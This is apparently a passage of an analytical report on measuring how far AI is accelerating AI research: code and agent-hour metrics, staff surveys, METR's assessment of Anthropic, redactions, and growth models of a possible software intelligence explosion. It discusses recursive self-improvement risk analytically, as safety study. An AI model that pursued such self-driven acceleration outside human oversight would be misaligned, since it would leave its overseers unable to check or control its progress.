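A company could hand agents most of the tasks in that inventory and still improve its models no faster than before. The agents might do work that nobody needed, or finish early and then wait for a person's decision or a training run. An evaluator therefore has to start with activity (the code, agent time and money that go into research), then measure uplift (how much more research gets done than would be without AI), and then the rate at which models improve. The measured increase tends to get smaller at each step. At Anthropic in 2026, code per engineer had risen eightfold, researchers put their own output at about four times what it would have been without AI, and METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures are compatible, because a researcher can write far more code without getting proportionately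 more research done, and can get more research done without shortening the time that a model takes to train.

### Code, agent hours and spending

Activity is the easiest thing to count because computers log it automatically. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Code per contributor had been about 2.5 times its 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they had no obvious reason to pad their work, but the company still calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

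OpenAI has also counted agent time: in September 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures only how long agents run, not what they discover. It therefore doesn't show that research has tripled in speed. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full workday, and the figure could even fall as agents improve, because an agent that learns to do the same job in half the time adds only half a workday.

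Spending has grown fastest of all. The value of OpenAI researchers' agent use, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, reads OpenAI's chart as showing $7,500 a day in mid-August for a researcher at the 90th percentile, about twice the level of five weeks earlier. Monthly doubling means an eightfold rise every quarter. Research at OpenAI plainly isn't speeding up that much, so each extra dollar must be producing much less progress than the one before. The spending does show that OpenAI thinks the work is worth a lot of compute, some of which it could have sold to customers, though the compute probably costs OpenAI much less than the list price.

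In November, OpenAI sorted its measures of research acceleration into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs included lines of code changed, experiments, and the company's own version of the capability index. Code seems out of place there, because a company writes code and runs experiments to get better models, and it can double both without getting those models any sooner.

### Asking researchers how much AI helps

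The next step is to find out how much more people accomplish with AI, and the easiest way is to ask them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic asked only about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded extra work that people take on because agents make it easy. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than 4×, but found the overall claim plausible.

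People can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to the effect of current agents. But the gap between perceived and actual speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

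In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools, and it reported the results the following February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for the original group (anywhere from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero. METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for fear that METR would forbid AI on them, so the trial missed much of the work on which AI helps most. One developer avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI.

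Two smaller problems were that METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, and that developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster. People's refusal to give up a tool doesn't prove that it speeds them up, since the developers of early 2025 also liked the tools that were slowing them down. But that refusal has made the most reliable method for measuring uplift hard to use.

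Researchers have meanwhile gone back to surveys, worded with some care. METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed the value of their work, a stricter question than how much they produce. Looking back, respondents put the multiple at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5× for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they had the 2025 trial in mind. METR (2026) had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, used in the company's February 2026 risk report, and found that it gave little evidence about the level of risk. Too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, the framing was a problem, and earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

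Even an honest and accurate estimate of 4× would be ambiguous. It could mean that AI is worth as much as having four times as many researchers, or as having the same researchers do everything, including thinking and talking to each other, four times as fast. The second is called serial uplift and is far more valuable, because four people usually can't finish in one week what one person would finish in four weeks. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research treats a true 4× serial uplift as a reason to expect advanced AI radically sooner, but doubts that the survey shows one. It would like Anthropic's leaders to define serial uplift precisely and publish their own estimates of it, and a third party to do the interviewing. A rough guess in the discussion of that post put the serial uplift from Mythos Preview at about 1.55×, less than half the survey's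 median.

### What eight times the code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, avoided surveys altogether. In a July 2026 note published by METR (2026), he asked how much more research a person must be getting done if they produce eight times as much code. He began with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

Y = C^α × N^(1−α)

Y is the value of a researcher's work, C is the amount of code they produce, N is the amount of other work they do (reading, planning, discussing results), and α is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. Kwa sets α at one half. He also assumes that AI helps only with code, so N stays the same while C rises eightfold. The uplift is then 8^½, or about 2.8×.

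An obvious complaint is that code may be useless without more of everything else, in which case an eightfold rise in code would be worth very little. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula with a further number, σ, for how easily code can take the place of other work. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, the uplift u and the measured rise in code M are

u = [α g^(σ−1) + (1 − α)]^(1/(σ−1))

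M = g^σ × u^(1−σ)

With M fixed at 8, the uplift hardly depends on σ. If code is a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.5), researchers would cut coding to about 17% of their day, and they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The uplift is then 2.7×. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), they would spend about 83% of the day coding, each hour would need to be only 4.8 times as productive, and the uplift is 2.9×. The two uplifts are close because the much larger productivity gain in the first case applies to work that soon stops being the bottleneck, while the moderate gain in the second applies to work that people can usefully do all day. A company could find out which case it is in by recording how its researchers spend their time.

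The calculation is robust to σ but sensitive to its other main assumption, that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the increase at Anthropic from 8× to 4.4× and gives an uplift of 2.1×. Much of the new code may also be barely useful code that nobody would have written by hand. If that halves the remaining increase, the uplift falls to about 1.5×. Kwa also acknowledges that people may be writing code because working with agents is fun.

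Kwa still thinks uplift at Anthropic was probably above 2×, and suggests about 2.5×, though others at METR disagree. Two good points support his view. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code by late 2025, so a growing share of AI-written code can't explain much of the rise from 2.5× to 8× since then. His assumption that AI gives no help outside coding must also make the estimate too low, by an unknown amount. The result seems sound as a range, perhaps 1.5× to 3×, which is below the surveys' 4×.

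Research needs compute as well as labour, so an uplift of 2.8× makes it less than 2.8 times as fast. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that, with compute unchanged, research speeds up by a factor of serial uplift to the power of 0.55. By this rule, an uplift of 2.8× makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5×. This explains how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that it was "well short of" a doubling while its staff felt several times more productive.

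### How METR measured progress at Anthropic

The most direct way to measure progress is to look at the models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough attempt by an outside group to measure progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and its forecasts for a future model. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

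METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind has to put models on one scale even though they took different tests, some of which are now too easy to separate good models from very good ones. Epoch AI's method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

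where a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that come closest to reproducing all the scores that models have actually obtained. Models that took some of the same tests tie the scale together, so that a 2024 model and a 2026 model can have comparable scores even if no single benchmark is informative about both.

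METR then compared how fast AECI scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. It could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees gained access. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic was making about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR varied such choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1×, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9×, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption about how task difficulty is distributed makes a large difference because capability has no natural unit. The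 test scores do not show whether a gain from 140 to 145 on the index is as big an improvement as one from 150 to 155. If the fit spaces the hardest benchmarks further apart, recent gains look larger and so does the acceleration. Fithian's objection to time horizons, that equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in difficulty, applies here too.

When METR included models from all developers, it got a speedup of 1.4×, compared with 1.9× for Anthropic's models alone. It offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated how good its models were, in which case some of the apparent speedup is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the figure for all developers is the misleading one. METR also notes that Anthropic's earlier rate may have been unusually slow, which would make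 a return to normal look like acceleration. In any of these cases, 1.9× would still describe how Anthropic's scores changed, but the explanations affect whether the figure applies to the whole industry.

Anthropic may have made one big advance and then carried on at its previous pace. Suppose the index normally rises 15 points a year, and one exceptional model adds another 7 points at once. The index would rise 22 points that year, almost one and a half times the usual amount, even though the pace was the same before and after the jump. Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about that model, asks whether the leap was temporary and estimates that two months of development produced a gain that would normally take half a year.

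The unreleased models continue the steeper line, which makes it harder to believe that Mythos Preview was a single step and that the rate hadn't otherwise changed. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue for a single step from the public models alone, but notes that adding the unreleased ones raised the estimate from about 1.7×, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9×.

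There could also have been both a jump and a faster pace. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the new model, it is 1.69 times the old one. On this reading, AI progress has sped up by roughly two-thirds, and the jump accounts for the rest of the 1.9×. dprkay also suspects that the pace was nearer 1.5× for much of 2026 and reached about 2× only recently. There are too few models, and the error bars are too wide, to tell from the graph which of these accounts is right.

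METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3× or 3×. Not everyone on the team agreed, and those who did relied on internal evidence as well as the index. The internal evidence matters because the index alone would support anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling.

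### Separating AI's help from other causes

Models can improve faster for reasons other than AI doing research. A company might train them on more compute, hire more people, buy better data or have a good idea. To credit AI with the acceleration, METR had to consider how much of it these causes could explain.

Training compute is the easiest factor to check, because a company knows how much it used. If training compute kept tripling every year, it would add the same amount to the index each year, and the line would stay straight. The line bends upwards only if compute starts growing faster or something else improves. METR examined Anthropic's figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

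Likewise, hiring explains the bend only if the company began adding useful researchers at a faster rate, because steady staff growth was already part of the old trend. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and by dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it. Hiring is difficult for outsiders to rule out because new staff take time to become useful and their quality is harder to measure than their number.

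The timing of the acceleration gives some evidence about its cause. An improvement in AI can affect the next model only after researchers have learned to use it and the next model has been trained. dprkay guesses this could take three to six months for advances in pretraining. The index began to rise faster in late 2025, before agents were doing much of the work on their own. Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview attributed the faster rise to human research advances, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D only between February and August 2026, so whatever started the acceleration may not explain why it continued.

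METR tentatively estimates that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. If the pace exactly doubled, taking away AI's 80% of the increase would leave Anthropic progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR reached the 80% figure by judgement and calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about the share, and one preferred an explanation that appears in the published version only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

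The interviews at least suggest how AI could be having this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". AI therefore seems to contribute to the acceleration mostly by helping people get more done, which makes the loop partly rather than fully closed.

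### Why doubled progress needs more than doubled labour

If AI has doubled the pace at which models improve, it must have multiplied researchers' productivity by a good deal more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, sets out the reasoning step by step. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it, a model's capability depends on the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses the compute. Software here includes better algorithms, architectures and training methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress. Where s is software's old contribution to growth and c is that of training compute, software must speed up by a factor k such that

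c + k × s = 2(c + s), so k = 2 + c/s

Software must now improve three times as fast if software and compute used to contribute equally, or two and a half times as fast if software used to contribute twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2× to 3× to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share in it.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so adding labour alone brings diminishing gains. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. The pace of software improvement then rises only with the square root of labour, so making it 2× to 3× faster needs a labour uplift of 4× to 9×. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so an uplift that doubles the pace at first would not keep it doubled months later. After allowing for this, she puts the uplift needed at perhaps 10×, with a great deal of uncertainty.

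By 10× she means serial uplift, as if every Anthropic researcher had ten days for each day that passed outside. She supports the figure with informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic staff voted by emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average in October was about 12×. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement between the two figures could easily be a coincidence, since people in 2025 were wrong even about whether AI sped up their work or slowed it down.

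Kwa's estimate was much lower. The first two rows of the table below start from Anthropic's code and work up to capability, using Kwa's assumptions for the first two steps and, for the last, the assumption that software and training compute contributed equally to earlier progress. The bottom row runs the same calculation backwards from a doubling.

| Assumption | Rise in useful code | Researcher uplift | Pace of software improvement | Pace of capability progress |
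|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every new line is worth as much as an old one | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same job | 4.4× | 2.1× | 1.5× | 1.25× |
| AI has doubled capability progress by speeding up coding alone | 54× | 7.4× | 3× | 2× |

Nobody believes that Anthropic's engineers are producing 54 times as much useful code. On these assumptions, faster coding can explain only part of a doubling in the pace of AI progress, perhaps a quarter to two-fifths. Agents may be helping just as much with other parts of research, such as monitoring runs and analysing results. Labour may matter more, relative to compute, than either Kwa or Cotra assumes. The code figures are also from the second quarter, and agents had improved by October. Or the true acceleration may be closer to the 1.3× that METR considered possible than to 2×. The calculation doesn't establish which of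 these explanations is right, but it shows that a doubling due to AI is a much stronger claim than it first sounds and needs evidence beyond the growth in code.

### How far to trust the estimate

That further evidence is mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the argument from the index, with its range of 1.1× to 2.9×, but not METR's reasons for settling on 2× or for giving AI 80% of the credit.

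Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, granted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. If so, publishing them could worsen the acceleration that METR was trying to measure. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method, but it is less convincing for a summary number, such as how much the growth of training compute changed, because competitors could learn little from it about how to copy the result.

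METR saw the evidence before Anthropic redacted it, so the redactions don't bias METR's conclusion, but the public has to take METR's word for it. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it used its right to say when a finding depended on redacted material. Selectively supplied data would be a worse problem, because METR couldn't have corrected for it, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion on that question, and the check had no direct bearing on the 2× figure, but dropping it shows that Anthropic controlled the scope of the work.

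Another worry is that an index built from benchmarks favours easily checked tasks, at which models have improved fastest. For this reason, METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and says that the link to wider real-world ability is uncertain. Most of the benchmarks in the index were also already too easy for Mythos Preview in April, so the best models' scores depend on a few hard tests and could change if a different reasonable set were chosen. But the index favoured easily checked tasks before October 2025 too, so this would produce a false acceleration only if benchmarks had become a worse guide to ability, for example because developers had begun training more heavily on similar tasks. That could well have happened, and the index can't show whether it did.

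Measures from outside the laboratory have problems of their own. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looks at the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, on the grounds that customers pay for what models can do. That revenue grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualised 8× in the first part of 2026. Total revenue could accelerate in this way even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic grew any faster than before. OpenAI's revenue had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten times, so the combined rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

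Anthropic also had a financial incentive to look as though it was pulling ahead. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public in the same month that METR published, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Tom's Hardware had raised a similar concern about the company's earlier figures on code, which were unaudited and appeared days after it filed to go public.

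METR has no such interest in the outcome. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of Claude, mostly for analysing the data. It disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

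Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a low number, because its own safety policy calls for action when AI doubles the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97× from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

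## Working out whether the loop would keep accelerating

The pace of AI progress can double once without doubling again. Suppose a company improves its algorithms enough each year to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) considers what happens if AI triples the speed of this improvement. A halving then takes four months instead of 12, and a year brings an eightfold gain instead of a twofold one. But if AI's contribution then stays the same, the next halving also takes at least four months, so the company gets a very valuable speed-up, but only once.

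For the pace to keep rising, each gain has to help produce the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) separates two steps: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and this larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. If only the first step happens, a company's progress jumps to a higher rate and stays there. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 is consistent with either a one-off speed-up or the start of a self-reinforcing one, because the two look the same for a while. To tell them apart, we need to know whether each round of improvement speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down.

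### The growth model

Economists have a standard way to put this question, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Applied to AI, it concerns software efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much compute for the same result. Its growth depends on research effort, R:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant δ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 52%, because some of them try the same things. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If β is 0.4 and effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by 24% each time efficiency doubles.

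AI research has already used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Nobody can make either discovery again. Bloom and colleagues (2020) documented the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research effort. Jones attributes technology's continued exponential growth to population growth, which increased the number of people looking for ideas. In his equation, growth keeps slowing if the number of researchers is fixed.

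AI could remove that limit because better software also supplies more researchers. If an AI system becomes twice as efficient to run, a company can run twice as many copies of it on the same chips. Suppose that AI does all the research and the company's stock of compute, C, stays fixed. Then R equals C × A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises. If they are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, therefore has a critical value of 1. It is the number of times that efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Above 1, each doubling of effort yields more than enough extra AI labour to pay for the next. Researchers call the resulting acceleration, with no growth in compute or human staff, a software intelligence explosion.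 (Some authors use the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

### Two worked cases

Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5, and every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15. Each doubling therefore takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The times form a geometric series, and their sum is finite:

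6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 46 months

The figure of 46 comes from the unrounded ratio, 0.8706. If the two exponents are swapped, r is 0.67 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The doubling times then have no finite sum, and progress continues but keeps slowing.

| Doublings completed | Gain in efficiency | Time taken if r = 1.5 | Next doubling if r = 1.5 | Time taken if r = 0.67 | Next doubling if r = 0.67 |
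|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 6 months | 0 | 6 months |
| 5 | 32× | 23 months | 3 months | 40 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 1,024× | 35 months | 1.5 months | 10 years | 2 years |
| 20 | about a million× | 43 months | 11 days | 50 years | 8 years |

These exponents are only illustrations, and r alone doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last and the whole series takes 90 months. How far r is from 1 also matters. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.56, r is 1.07, and the first ten doublings take 53 months, compared with 60 months if r were exactly 1. Few people would notice the difference in the first year or two, so a laboratory could pass the critical value without any visible change in pace, and an r just above 1 would be much less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests.

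### What the infinite result means

Taken literally, the case with r = 1.5 has efficiency passing every finite level before month 46 is over, which mathematicians call a singularity. Infinite efficiency would mean training a model with no compute, which is impossible, so the equation must stop holding before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a theoretical essay published by Forethought, doubts that anyone working on these models expects efficiency to become infinite. People who use the models claim only that the curve may fit well for part of the way. That part could be brief and still cover a huge range of capability.

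One reason progress could slow is that software has limits. Even the best possible neural network needs some minimum amount of computation, chips have physical limits, and some skills require training data that nobody has collected. Progress could also stall well below these limits because of some weakness in the AI systems that started the loop.

The other reason is that improvements take time to go round the loop. The equation treats research as continuous, so that a gain made in the morning helps with the afternoon's work. But someone, or some system, has to find an improvement, build it into a new model and put the model to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one round the generation time, and proves that capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough to have a finite sum and the gains add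 up without limit. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years.

This can't happen if there is any minimum generation time, even an hour, however large the gain from each round. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but if it changes nothing else, it will probably soon run out of things to improve. A better method of pretraining takes months to have an effect, and a new technology for making chips takes decades. In the table above, each doubling after the twentieth would have to take less than 11 days, including the time to train any new model.

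*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore suggests that progress would go through four phases. It starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can manage. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress continues at a steady but much faster exponential rate, and finally it levels off. The growth model with r above 1 would describe only the second phase, when the growth rate is rising.

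A also measures efficiency, not intelligence. A company with a million times the AI labour would have a million times as many workers of the kind it already had. They probably couldn't replace one outstanding researcher, however many there were. Tadepalli points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. But the equation could also underestimate acceleration, because it leaves out the possibility that AI spends effort on becoming more intelligent.

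### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio can be inferred from history. Suppose that over some period efficiency grew at a steady rate, g_A, while research effort grew at a rate g_R. The extra effort must then have exactly offset the extra difficulty, so that λ × g_R = β × g_A. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

Estimating r requires knowing only how fast software improved and how fast the effort behind it grew. Both rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that triples each year has a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

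Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, did this in 2025. They compared the doubling times of efficiency in several fields with the growth of research inputs, and concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a further estimate the same year from computer vision, where researchers have long tracked how much compute a program needs to classify a standard set of images. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated r for both language models and vision. Erdil and colleagues had used chess programs in 2024. Tadepalli collected these figures and added an estimate in October 2026:

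| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

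Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Several of the six rows also rely on the same few data sets, so they are less independent than they look. This evidence is enough to say that a self-feeding acceleration is possible, and perhaps somewhat more likely than not if AI could do all the research.

Most studies measure how much compute it takes to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute it takes to run each one. Tadepalli therefore gives most weight to the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. After allowing for cheaper hardware, that cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Tadepalli combines this figure with three estimates from training to get an efficiency gain of about 2.5× a year (a rate of 0.92). Staff at leading laboratories grew by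 about 2.4× a year (a rate of 0.86), so the ratio of the two rates is 1.07.

### Whether AI can do enough of the work

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli drops that assumption and asks whether the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking fast enough for an explosion. An explosion then requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

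To estimate the return for capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's suite. Tasks become rarer at a regular rate as they get longer, so each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that came from extra training compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Horizons in real work seem to be much shorter than on benchmarks and may be growing more slowly, which would lower the return. But the return would have to fall by more than two-thirds before capability became a tighter limit than efficiency. The assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it is more doubtful, because some short tasks could still be hard for AI, such as choosing a research direction, which may take a good researcher ten minutes.

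Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the literature. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli cautions that this is not a 49% chance of an explosion, because the ranges cover only what researchers have published, not everything that could be wrong. The calculation is more informative about where the uncertainty comes from. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of it, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

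### How fast software efficiency is improving

The most important input is how fast algorithms become more efficient, and it is also the one researchers disagree about most. According to an influential 2024 estimate based on 231 language models, the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance falls to about a third each year, a 3× gain in efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates the gain at about 6× a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) lists further estimates of 3.5× and 10× a year for the whole process of making a model, including the training that follows pretraining.

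With staff growing at the rate Tadepalli uses, a threefold gain implies an r of about 1.3, a sixfold gain 2.1 and a tenfold gain 2.7. At face value, the sixfold figure puts r well above the critical value. However, it includes improvements in what a model can do for a given amount of training, which don't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it. Using the figure in the growth model therefore requires assuming that training efficiency and running efficiency improve together.

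An experiment by Gundlach and colleagues gives a much lower estimate. They retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations to measure how much each one helped. They could account for a gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help only when developers also train on much more compute. The remaining gain was about 2.6× in eleven years, or 9% a year, which would give an r of only 0.1. This is probably too pessimistic as a guide to the next few years, because laboratories already train at large scale and can still find methods that suit it. But it is a serious objection to treating the historical rate of software progress as the effect of research alone, because compute was also growing quickly, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth.

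Measuring research effort is difficult too. Tadepalli counts staff. Cunningham and colleagues would rather count everything that goes into research (people, compute for experiments and compute for running agents), weighted by how much a company spends on each. They assume effort has grown about threefold a year, so a threefold gain in efficiency gives an r of 1. Effort is probably growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anyone who updates the efficiency figure for 2026 but still counts only people will get an r that is too high, because some of the progress that looks like better returns came from extra effort.

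### Whether past returns would hold at higher speed

All these estimates come from years in which effort grew two- or threefold annually and people did nearly all the research. They are useful as forecasts only if λ and β stay the same when effort doubles every few months and comes from AI. Duplication could get worse, since thousands of copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas. It could also get better, because agents can share results immediately and don't compete for credit. I know of no principled way to settle this from historical data, so a laboratory would have to test it, for instance by giving similar projects different numbers of agents and comparing the results.

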